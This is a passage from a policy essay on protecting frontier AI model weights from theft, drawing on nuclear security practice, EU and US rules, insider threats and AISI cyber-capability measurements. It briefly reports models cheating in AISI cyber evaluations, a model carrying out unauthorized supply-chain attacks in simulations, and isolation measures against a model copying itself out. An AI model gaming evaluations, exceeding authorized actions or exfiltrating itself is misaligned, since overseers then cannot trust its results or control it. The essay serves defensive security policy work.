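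OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties stricter protection to "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, quotes the framework's rule that models at or approaching the Critical level need additional security during development, whether or not OpenAI releases them. The rule does not identify the attacker. The author welcomes the rule but finds the details of the extra security vague or missing, and sees the same lack of detail at other leading companies.

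In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, but it did not name an attacker that the protections had to withstand. xAI's framework from the same year named a motivated non-state actor, which excluded states.

Few of these commitments are specific enough for an outsider to know exactly what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted largely from other dangerous industries, including nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores cover much more than security and predate Anthropic's rewrite, but they show that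 companies could promise more by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

The essay estimates that the leading companies' actual security is roughly SL3. If so, they are not yet prepared for the routine operations of leading states, whatever their policies contain.

### The EU's security goal

European law comes closer to requiring an adversary baseline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are classified as posing systemic risk, to protect those models adequately against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, according to a statement by its chairs that the Future of Life Institute republished.

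A company that signs the chapter must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The company must also consider its models' current and likely future capabilities.

The company then chooses measures to meet its goal. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy group, lists protection against software flaws, unauthorized network access, the theft of unreleased weights, and insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes four measures against insiders:

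- background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights;
- training in how to recognize and report insider threats;
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out;
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering.

The Security Goal is the part of the code most like a design basis threat, but each company writes its own. The code does not set a number of attackers, a budget or a level on RAND's scale. The goal has to cover states only if the company expects them to attack, so a company that claimed not to expect this could leave them out. A developer that has publicly predicted such attacks would find that claim hard to defend, though it could still argue that they lie in the future.

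The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can show in another way that their security is adequate. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might influence what the rest of the world expects of developers.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the company to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

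The Commission could therefore object that a company's goal leaves out an attacker the company plainly ought to expect, which is an advantage over a purely voluntary policy. But the Commission would first have to decide which attackers are strong enough to matter, case by case and after the company had built its defenses. Publishing a minimum attacker in advance would be fairer to developers and easier to enforce.

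### American laws and the White House accord

American state laws have so far focused more on requiring developers to have a security policy than on specifying which attackers it must address. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks, including how they stop people inside or outside the company from altering or taking unreleased weights. Those people could be anyone from an employee to a foreign intelligence service, and the developer decides how strong an attacker to prepare for.

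The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers can choose how specific their commitments are, and the fines give them a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to stop a state service with a budget of $10 million has made a definite commitment that the authorities can enforce, so it risks much more than one that promises only "appropriate" security.

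According to GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Basing a law on existing policies makes it easier for companies to follow, but it also carries the policies' gaps into the law, including the lack of a defined attacker.

President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which are ways to supervise a company's security but do not establish which attackers it should withstand. Without a description of those attackers, an auditor can confirm that a security measure is in place but can't tell whether it is good enough.

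### Can a company lower its own standard?

Anthropic can change its policy without any government's permission. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

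Anthropic publicly recorded that it had widened the exception for insiders and explained why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable correction from a retreat when a company doesn't record its changes and reasons.

Even when an AI company publishes a change to its policy, its managers can decide on that change among themselves. The American nuclear industry had to persuade the Commission to weaken the design basis threat, and GAO could later examine the decision.

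There are good reasons to let developers revise their standards quickly. Models change every few months, and a company that could never lower a requirement would be reluctant to set an ambitious one. A sensible compromise would let a developer strengthen its baseline at once but require a regulator's approval to weaken it.

### Who checks?

Anthropic mostly checks itself. Under ASL-3, it planned independent tests by expert attackers and an outside check of its threat analysis, but its chief executive and responsible officer decided whether it had met the standard. The current policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its own procedures, but not of whether those procedures worked.

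Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. An outsider must review any report that covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold if the public version leaves out important information. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Other companies often have less oversight, and seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit.

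Self-reporting can reveal serious failures, though sometimes late. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms its contractors used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months and affected about 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted. The gap began in May 2025, the month Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders because it was more worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards.

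Nobody is known to have stolen weights through this gap, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it. But an inspector with the right to test the system might have found it in the first week. The EU code requires regular independent security reviews, which should help if the reviewers test the defenses rather than only read about them.

### When rivals choose different attackers

A thief who wants a powerful model can steal it from a company with weaker defenses. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and in a given year thieves have a 10 percent chance of success against each of the two careful developers and a 50 percent chance against the careless one. If these chances are independent, thieves have about a 60 percent chance of getting at least one model.

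If one careful company cuts its own risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, the total falls only to about 55 percent. If the careless company cuts its risk to 10 percent, the total falls to 27 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a common minimum can matter more than excellent security at one company. Real thieves also look for the easiest target, which makes the weakest developer's security matter even more.

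This supports Anthropic's complaint that it cannot make the industry safe alone, but gives less support to the company's earlier proposal for responding to that problem. In version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In the example, a careful company that let its risk rise to 50 percent would raise the total from 60 to 78 percent. Its contribution would be small only if theft from the careless rival were already almost certain.

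Several companies measure their risk against their competitors', and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. This could happen without bad faith, because each company can point to another's lower standard.

Anthropic's current policy partly guards against this. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match their protection. In the more difficult case of a close race with one careless competitor, it promises only to consider a pause.

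Only a rule that binds every developer can settle that case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds operators to a common threat, so an operator cannot justify weak defenses by pointing to another plant. An AI regulator could likewise set a common threat for models of similar capability, but a national regulator's rule would not bind a careless developer abroad.

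## Specifying a cyber attacker

A regulator that wanted to set a common threat for all AI developers would have to describe attackers who work mainly through computers. The American nuclear rule, published online by the government as eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, gives little help with this because its entire description of the cyber attacker is "A cyber attack." Its description of the armed force that might sabotage a reactor takes up almost 200 words.

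The rule also leaves it unclear whether a cyber attack can accompany an armed attack. It includes the phrase "may be coordinated with an external assault" for a vehicle bomb, but not for a cyber attack. An operator could read this to mean that the cyber and armed attacks are separate events, although armed attackers would benefit if a break-in to the plant's network disabled the alarms as they arrived.

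One commenter on the draft rule had wanted independent experts to assess the weaknesses of the full range of computer systems in nuclear plants, and the design basis threat to incorporate their findings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed with the comment but added only the three words. It dealt with cyber defenses in a separate rule, which it finished in 2009.

### Why cyber attackers are harder to bound

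Armed attackers have to bring everything they use to the site. Ten people need vehicles, a truck can carry a limited amount of explosive, and each extra person makes it more likely that the police will hear of the plan. An official who writes "ten attackers with rifles and one truck" therefore sets a real limit on the attack, which an engineer can use to calculate how thick a wall has to be.

Once somebody has written an attack program, a hundred people can copy it for free and use it against a hundred sites. Attackers who work over the internet can also try again after they fail, often without being identified, whereas members of an armed team that fails at the fence are usually killed or arrested.

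Undisclosed flaws are the hardest part of a cyber attacker's capability to bound. These are mistakes in software or hardware that the attacker knows about and the manufacturer does not, so no fix exists. A security manager who can test a wall against a known weight of explosive has no equivalent test for a network with an unknown flaw. The effect of one more flaw is also unpredictable, since it may be useless to the attackers or may let them bypass a defense that would otherwise have stopped a much larger team.

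There is also less evidence about cyber attackers. For armed attackers, the Commission could draw on hundreds of past terrorist attacks. When it decides which tactics to include, its staff consider those that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. This works for truck bombs, but an intelligence service keeps the security flaws it finds secret, and a company may never notice that someone has copied its files.

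Officials can still describe a cyber attacker. They can specify limits on the attacker's money, people, time and starting access, and they can decide how many undisclosed flaws to assume without knowing what the flaws are.

### The American rule for nuclear computers

Section 73.54, reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, gave reactor operators until November 23, 2009, to submit a cyber security plan. Operators must provide high assurance that they can protect their computers and networks against cyber attacks "up to and including the design basis threat." The rule covers four groups of systems:

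- those that keep the reactor safe;
- those that protect it from attackers, such as alarms;
- those needed in an emergency, including communications with people outside the plant;
- supporting equipment that would harm any of these functions if an attacker took control of it.

The operator must protect these systems from attacks that alter or expose data or software, block access, or disturb the equipment. It must analyze its systems to identify the devices that need protection, which the Commission calls critical digital assets. The controller of a cooling pump would be one example.

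In many cases it is less obvious which equipment the rule covers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft guide, the Commission extended the rule in 2010 to equipment outside the reactor systems if it had a connection to radiological safety. In 2012 it accepted the industry's method for identifying critical assets, with two exceptions. The method wrongly left out computers that belong to the plant's security program, and its wording could have excluded the digital equipment used to test and maintain safety systems. The second exception is important because technicians connect this equipment directly to the safety systems, so it could carry malicious software past every barrier on the network.

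In 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to narrow the rule to concentrate on assets that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The Commission refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*.

Most of the practical detail is in two guides. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010). Operators don't have to follow it, but they must justify using another method. The other is NEI 08-09, the industry's template for writing a cyber security plan. An early version is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010).

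The Commission's guide arranges a plant's computers in five levels of security, according to Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. Office computers belong in the outer levels and the most important controls in the innermost. Plants typically separate the inner levels from the rest with one-way links, devices that can carry data out but not back in. An engineer in the office can then read a pump's temperature, but neither the engineer nor a hacker who has taken over the engineer's computer can send the pump a command.

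The guide adds a long list of technical, operational and management controls. Operators identified so many critical assets that the Nuclear Energy Institute published another guide in 2017 to help them apply the controls faster.

### An attacker or a list of controls?

Section 73.54 formally starts from an attacker, because it refers to the design basis threat, but in practice it works mostly as a list of controls.

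The Commission's staff adapted the controls in the "high impact" baseline of NIST's catalog to nuclear plants. That baseline is a standard set of measures for systems whose failure would do severe harm. An organization chooses a baseline based on the damage a failure could cause, so a plant would start from the same set whether it expected an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service.

If the government adds two people to the armed force that a nuclear plant must defend against, the plant may need more guards or a better door. But the recommended controls against hackers stay the same, even as hackers improve, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revises its guide. It issued the first revision in February 2023, thirteen years after the original.

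In April 2003 the Commission ordered operators to prepare for additional characteristics of a cyber attack, and it withholds the details from the public. Operators may therefore know far more about the assumed attacker than the three words reveal, and their plans may reflect it. The rule also goes beyond a checklist by requiring that an attack not impair the functions of the protected assets. But the published method derives a set of controls from the harm a failure could do. It does not require the operator to show that a particular attacker, with stated skills and resources, would fail.

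A list of controls is easier to justify for a reactor than for an AI developer. A reactor's safety systems don't need the internet, so they can sit behind a one-way link, which stops remote attacks by amateurs and state services alike. When a barrier works regardless of the attacker's skill, describing that skill in detail adds little.

The same link would not stop someone from stealing model weights, because it lets data out. A developer could reverse the link, but then customers would get no answers from the model. The developer has to keep an outbound channel open, so protection against theft depends on what the thief can do with that channel. Describing the attacker is therefore more important for AI than for reactors.

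Public descriptions from other countries offer only a little more. The IAEA's model form has a section on computer attacks, but the form is blank, and a government would normally keep its completed copy secret. Drake (2026), a computer security specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, groups the history of nuclear cyber security under three headings (protecting assets, protecting functions and building security into the design), none of which is about the attacker.

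### What the June 2026 proposal would change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists a draft second revision of the guide, DG-5085, dated June 23, 2026. The draft accompanies that month's security proposal. The commission expects it to cut about 19 percent of the controls by concentrating on safety and security instead of "general cybersecurity hygiene." Operators could also take credit for good practices they already follow that aren't listed in the guide.

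The Commission justifies the cut by operating experience. It doesn't argue in the proposal that the remaining controls would stop the same attacker as before, though one would expect that argument if the list of controls had been based on the attacker. The cut may well remove paperwork without making any plant easier to attack.

New applicants for reactor licenses could choose between section 73.54 and a newer rule, section 73.110, which the Commission wrote for advanced reactors. Both rules rely on the same three words to describe the attacker, but they differ in what operators must protect. Section 73.110, *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, has operators start from the possible consequences of an attack. They must protect the digital assets that prevent a release of radiation above a set dose, and those that their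 physical security depends on, in proportion to the harm an attack could do. This is close to the narrower scope that the industry asked for in 2014. For example, section 73.54 expressly covers emergency communications with the outside, while under section 73.110 their protection would depend on the operator's analysis.

The proposal would also abolish the separate system for reporting cyber attacks. No operator has used it, because they have reported such events through the ordinary channels for safety and security incidents. Merging the two makes sense as long as the Commission can still identify the cyber cases. Otherwise its threat staff would lose an easy way to see whether cyber attacks on plants are becoming more common.

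The Commission would also let people view Safeguards Information over a network with certain protections, instead of only on unconnected computers. It cites the design basis threat's focus on non-state attackers, which is an odd reason because foreign intelligence services are good at stealing documents from networks.

### A one-page specification for an AI developer

An AI regulator could describe a cyber attacker in much more detail than the American rule does and still fit the description on one page. The table gives an example for an attacker who wants to copy a model's weights. The first column of figures describes a criminal group at RAND's OC3 level, and the second describes a routine state operation at OC4. The limits on people, money and time roughly follow RAND. Everything else is invented, and all the figures are illustrative.

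| Field | Criminal group (OC3) | State operation (OC4) | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 experienced hackers | 100 people, including hardware specialists and recruiters | Whether the security team can handle that many intruders working at once |
| Budget | $1 million | $10 million | Whether any defense would fall to something the attacker could afford to buy |
| Time | 6 months | 12 months | Whether monitoring would notice an intruder who does very little for that long |
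| Starting access | None | Control of one office computer | Whether someone who starts there can reach the weights |
| Undisclosed flaws | 1, in common software | 5, including 1 in the software that isolates the weights | Whether the weights stay safe after that many defenses fail without warning |
| Supply-chain reach | Can alter one free software package | Can alter one delivery of hardware or one supplier's update | Whether staff catch a harmless altered item before they install it |
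| Physical presence | None | Two people who can enter as contractors for a day | Whether visitors can reach the servers or connect a device |
| AI assistance | The best model anyone can download, with $100,000 of computing | The best model any company has, without safeguards, with $2 million of computing | Whether the defenses hold when testers use the same AI and the same amount of computing |

The row on undisclosed flaws shows how to set a limit on something unknown. The developer can let testers choose any five defenses to get past, as if each had a flaw, and see whether the rest protect the weights. This way, testers don't need to find five real flaws. A developer that fails only when testers get past three or more defenses passes this part of the test for the criminal group but not for the state.

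The fields also have to be consistent with each other, as the IAEA advises for armed attackers. The browser flaw in RAND's example cost about $500,000. At that price, one flaw would take half of the criminal group's budget, and five would take a quarter of the state's. If an official listed five flaws for the criminal group, the description would be unrealistic because the group could not afford them.

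The specification would leave some questions to judgment. Two testers with the same budget may differ greatly in talent, and no test can rule out a method that none of the testers thought of. But the specification would still be much more specific than an instruction to protect against "sophisticated attackers." An auditor could repeat the test a year later, and a developer that thought five flaws were too many could dispute that number.

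In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, advises companies to state what tools, skills and resources they assume attackers have. The advice concerns people who misuse a model to attack others, but the same details are useful when the developer is the target. The forum found that company frameworks mostly consider how AI helps low-skilled attackers, and generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled and well-funded groups, which are also the most able to steal a developer's weights.

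### How fast AI changes the attacker

The last row of the specification would go out of date first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models carry out cyber attacks by themselves. It gives them tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a test system, and measures the length of each task by the time a human expert would need. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

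AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate had been eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

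A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a slightly slower pace. The length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

At 4.7 months per doubling, task length would double about 5.1 times between reviews held two years apart, growing about 34-fold. The table gives the growth for other intervals and doubling times.

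| Time between reviews | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 4.3-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 18 months | 4.8-fold | 8.9-fold | 14-fold |
| 24 months | 8-fold | 18-fold | 34-fold |

Within three months, AISI revised the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which more than quadruples the two-year figure. AISI warns that the trend is not a prediction.

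The measurements have other weaknesses. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so the test could no longer measure how good the best models were. AISI had also limited how much text a model could process on each task, because without the limit the models succeeded too often to measure. In a later post, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

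The February figure appears to be AISI's latest doubling time, although the institute has continued to test new models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The ability to attack a supply chain used to suggest a large organization with patient staff, but a regulator should now ask whether an AI system could provide some of that ability.

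### Why the threat does not grow 34-fold

A 34-fold increase in task length would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 16 minutes to about nine hours. That is a big change in what a model can do unaided, but it doesn't mean 34 times as many thefts or a 34 times greater chance that a theft succeeds.

Many parts of an attack don't depend on the length of the hacking tasks that AI can handle. Suppose a theft takes 100 months of human work, with 60 spent on tasks that AI can do and 40 on recruiting an insider, renting buildings and moving money. Even if AI did its share without any human labor, the attackers would still need 40 months of work. AI would therefore reduce their labor by at most a factor of 2.5, even if it could handle much longer tasks.

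The targets in the tests are also easier to attack than a careful developer would be. In two larger AISI exercises, a model attacks a simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at one exercise and three of ten at the other. But the networks were small, the model started with access, and nobody was watching for intruders or shutting them out. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses.

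AI's ability to complete longer tasks matters less for strong states than for criminals. A state that already employs hundreds of experts can finish a nine-hour task without AI, so AI mainly saves it time and wages. A criminal group may gain an ability it never had. In the example above, a gang that could put in only 40 months of work can now attempt an operation that used to need 100 months.

The threat could therefore also grow by more than the labor savings suggest. If twenty gangs become able to do what only a few states could before, the number of capable attackers has jumped, even though each gang saves only a modest amount of labor. A regulator can use AISI's figures as a sign that the assumed attacker may be out of date, but still has to work out by how much.

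### How often to review the baseline

The three words in the American rule never go out of date because they give no details that could become outdated. A specification detailed enough to test against needs regular revision, and some fields need it more often than others. The number of people a criminal group can employ, or of contractors it can send into a building, will probably change little in a year, but what its software can do may change in a few months.

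Nuclear schedules are slow by comparison. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and American operators review their own programs every 24 months. The June 2026 proposal would replace the 24-month interval with one that depends on risk. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow almost sixfold even between yearly reviews.

A regulator could avoid rewriting the AI field so often by defining it relative to the best available model, as the example does. Testers would then always use the current best model. But a developer could pass a test in March and fall short in June because another company had released a better one. Developers would need a grace period to retest and fix any weaknesses.

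The gap between closed and open models suggests how long that period could be. Companies can monitor and restrict the users of a closed model, while anyone can download and run an open one. AISI reported in July 2026 that recent open models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models are also much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

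A developer that sees a new ability in a closed model thus has about four months before criminals can download a model with a similar ability. A sensible rule would require the developer to repeat its tests against the OC3 attacker within that time, and would shorten the deadline if the gap between closed and downloadable models kept shrinking. The regulator could review the slower-changing fields once a year, and sooner after a serious theft.

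The deadline should be shorter for OC4. A state may have its own advanced models or stolen ones, so its hackers need not wait for an open release. The developer of a new model is the first to know what it can do, and should test its own defenses against that model before any customer gets access.

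## Insiders and researcher access

An employee may already be able to open the model weights, while a hacker who controls one office computer still has to find a way to reach them. The IAEA's 2020 guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* defines an insider as someone with authorized access who could commit a harmful act or help others commit one. Access, authority over other people or knowledge of the site may each be enough to make an insider dangerous. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely visits the plant could still send out a false delivery order.

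### Passive, active and violent insiders

The American design basis threat includes both passive and active insiders, and mentions violence only as one example of active help. The IAEA treats violence as a separate distinction, because it affects how an insider is likely to behave:

- Passive insiders give information to another attacker and do nothing else. They will probably stop if someone is likely to identify them.
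- Active, non-violent insiders steal, or help others to attack, by stealth or deceit. They may risk someone noticing the theft, but probably not someone finding out who did it.
- Active, violent insiders are also willing to use force against their colleagues.
- Unwitting insiders help an attacker without knowing it, for example by clicking a link in a disguised email.

An awkward question from a colleague may be enough to stop a non-violent insider, while guards have to treat a violent one like an outside attacker. Someone stealing model weights has little need for violence, so an AI developer should worry mostly about the other three types of insider.

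An insider who helps outsiders depends on them and has to communicate with them, which gives the police or an intelligence agency a chance to discover the plot. An insider who acts alone can choose the easiest target and the best moment. The IAEA warns that a lone insider may steal material over a long time, in amounts too small for the plant's instruments to detect, or may do one suspicious thing and wait to see whether anyone reacts.

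Collusion between insiders is the hardest case to plan for. The IAEA acknowledges that there are too many combinations of people to write a scenario for each, and suggests evaluating the measures that hinder collusion instead. Reducing the number of people with access helps because the number of possible pairs falls faster than the number of people. A developer that cuts access from 200 people to 20 removes 90 percent of the possible lone insiders and 99 percent of the possible pairs, which fall from 19,900 to 190.

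Requiring two people to work together can stop one dishonest employee but may do nothing against two who collude. An operator therefore needs to know how many insiders to expect, and the public American rule omits that number.

### What nuclear operators do about insiders

Before operators let anyone enter the protected parts of a reactor site without an escort, Section 73.56 of the U.S. nuclear regulations requires a background investigation and a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues must also watch for worrying changes in behavior. For people who want to read restricted security information, the regulations define a background check as including at least an FBI criminal record check, past jobs, education and personal references.

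The IAEA recommends checking for reasons someone might turn against the plant or give in to blackmail, such as debts, addiction, a grievance or an extreme ideology. It also recommends repeating the checks, most often for people with the most access, because a reliable employee can develop these problems years after being hired.

Fitness-for-duty programs, under Part 26 of the same rules, test workers for drugs and alcohol and limit their hours. They prevent accidents and may identify people whom an attacker could easily pressure, but they will not detect a spy who is fit for duty.

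Each reactor operator must also have an insider mitigation program. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preliminary Proposed Rule Language*, which reprints the existing duty with some draft changes, the program must monitor whether people with unescorted access remain trustworthy. It must also use several layers of defense to limit how much an insider could weaken the plant's ability to prevent sabotage. This second requirement is based on the assumption that some dishonest people will pass the checks.

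The layers include separating duties so that nobody has enough access, authority and knowledge to complete an attack alone. For the most sensitive areas, the IAEA describes a two-person rule. Both people must be able to see each other and the material, and must know the work well enough to recognize a wrong step. The rule weakens when two people have worked together for years and stopped paying attention, so the IAEA advises managers to rotate the pairs.

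In August 2014, somebody drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of reactor 4 at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium. The turbine overheated, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. No radiation escaped, because the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant. Investigators suspected an insider but have never publicly identified the person.

The case shows how hard it is to identify an insider afterwards among everyone who had a good reason to be there. It also shows a limit of designing only against radiological sabotage, because an operator could keep an insider from damaging the reactor core and still lose months of production.

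#### The checks that would become looser

The security proposal of June 2026 would relax several requirements for fitness for duty. Pillsbury, an American law firm, describes these changes among others:

- Operators would randomly test most of their employees at a rate of 25 percent a year instead of 50 percent. The higher rate would remain for contractors, vendors and employees with critical safety or security work.
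- Staff would take refresher training every 24 months instead of every 12.
- Some construction workers could work under escort without joining a fitness-for-duty program.
- A professional could judge by video whether someone is fit for work, usually with a trained person in the room.
- At a new plant, the full program would start when fuel goes into the reactor, not when it arrives on site.

The proposal's shift from detailed steps to broader criteria also extends to access authorization, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

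At the lower testing rate, a typical employee would face a random test about once every four years instead of every two. The Commission justifies the change on the grounds that these employees have rarely failed tests or tried to cheat. The change seems to weaken security against insiders only slightly, since drug tests were never a good way to find them. Escorting construction workers deserves more attention, because it works only if the escort understands the job well enough to notice when a worker deliberately installs something wrong.

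### Who can reach what at an AI developer

AI companies do not appear to publish how many of their staff can access the weights of their best models. Anthropic's earlier security standard excluded employees who could request such access, and the company has said only that there are few of them. Thiergart said in her May 2025 talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centers.

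Many more people normally need access to the code and the training systems. A training run can go wrong because of the data, the software or a faulty chip, and an engineer who can see only one of these may never find the cause. Researchers also build on each other's experiments, and they need to see the failed ones to avoid repeating them.

Research methods are harder to restrict than weights because, as RAND points out, they are in code, documents, messages and people's memories rather than on a few secure servers.

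The case for broad access is weaker for the weights. Most researchers need to use a model, and many need to study its internal workings, but few need their own copy. A developer could let them run approved experiments on a secure server and receive only the results. This would be slower than working with the model directly, especially for researchers who do not yet know what to look for.

Outsiders may need access too. The IAEA counts vendors, contractors and even the regulator's inspectors as possible insiders. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense research institute RUSI, sets out the risks of each kind of access that outside evaluators and independent researchers might have. A developer should not use these risks as an excuse to keep evaluators out, because an evaluator who can only send questions to the model is much less dangerous than an employee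 who can copy its weights.

### Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

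While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company and then founded his own. According to the Department of Justice, he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

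In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade secret convictions stand, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that he would, when he copied the files.

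On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

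In the IAEA's terms, Ding was an active, non-violent insider who stole slowly. He may not have been very skilled. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," although at the sentencing the judge called it "systematic" and "brazen." Either way, he copied files for about eleven months, and they were still in his account when he downloaded them in December.

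Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about the access, many other people could have taken those documents too.

The sentence was nearly twice the top of the recommended range of zero to six months, but it is unlikely to deter other thieves much. Someone who hopes to found a valuable company might accept a year in prison, so developers can't rely on punishment to deter insiders.

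The outcome also supports the Commission's practice of describing attackers by what they can do rather than who they work for. Even after a full investigation and a trial, prosecutors could not prove that Ding meant to help a government.

### Three attacks on the same weights

Suppose a developer keeps one model on isolated servers, and 20 employees may ask to work with its weights. Another of the 20 must approve each request. The servers run only code that a second engineer has reviewed, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. A separate security team watches the records.

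In one version of the attack, an employee tells a foreign intelligence service how the system works but never touches the weights. In another, one of the 20 acts alone and tries to copy the weights. In the third, two of the 20 work together to copy them. The table shows how each defense would perform against each version. The setup and the judgments in the table are illustrative.

| Measure | Passive insider | One active insider | Two active insiders together | Cost to researchers |
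|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing sensitive details only with those who need them | Works well, since the insider has less to tell | Helps a little | Weaker, because two people can combine what they know | Slower debugging, repeated work |
| Approval by a colleague | Does not stop the leak | Works if the colleague looks carefully | Fails if they can approve each other | Waiting and interruptions |
| Independent review of code | Does not stop the leak, but hinders the outsiders | Works if the reviewer understands the code | Fails if one writes it and the other reviews it | Delays, and no quick changes during an experiment |
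| Limit on outgoing data | Still slows the outsiders | Slows the copying | Slows it, unless one of them controls the limit | Moving a model between sites becomes difficult |
| Monitoring by a separate team | May miss a conversation outside work | Likely to notice unusual copying | Works unless one belongs to that team | Less privacy, more questions about honest work |

Requiring a colleague's approval, the most common defense against insiders, does not stop a passive insider, who only describes the system to outsiders and never needs to request access to the weights. The measures that still help are those that would slow any well-informed outsider.

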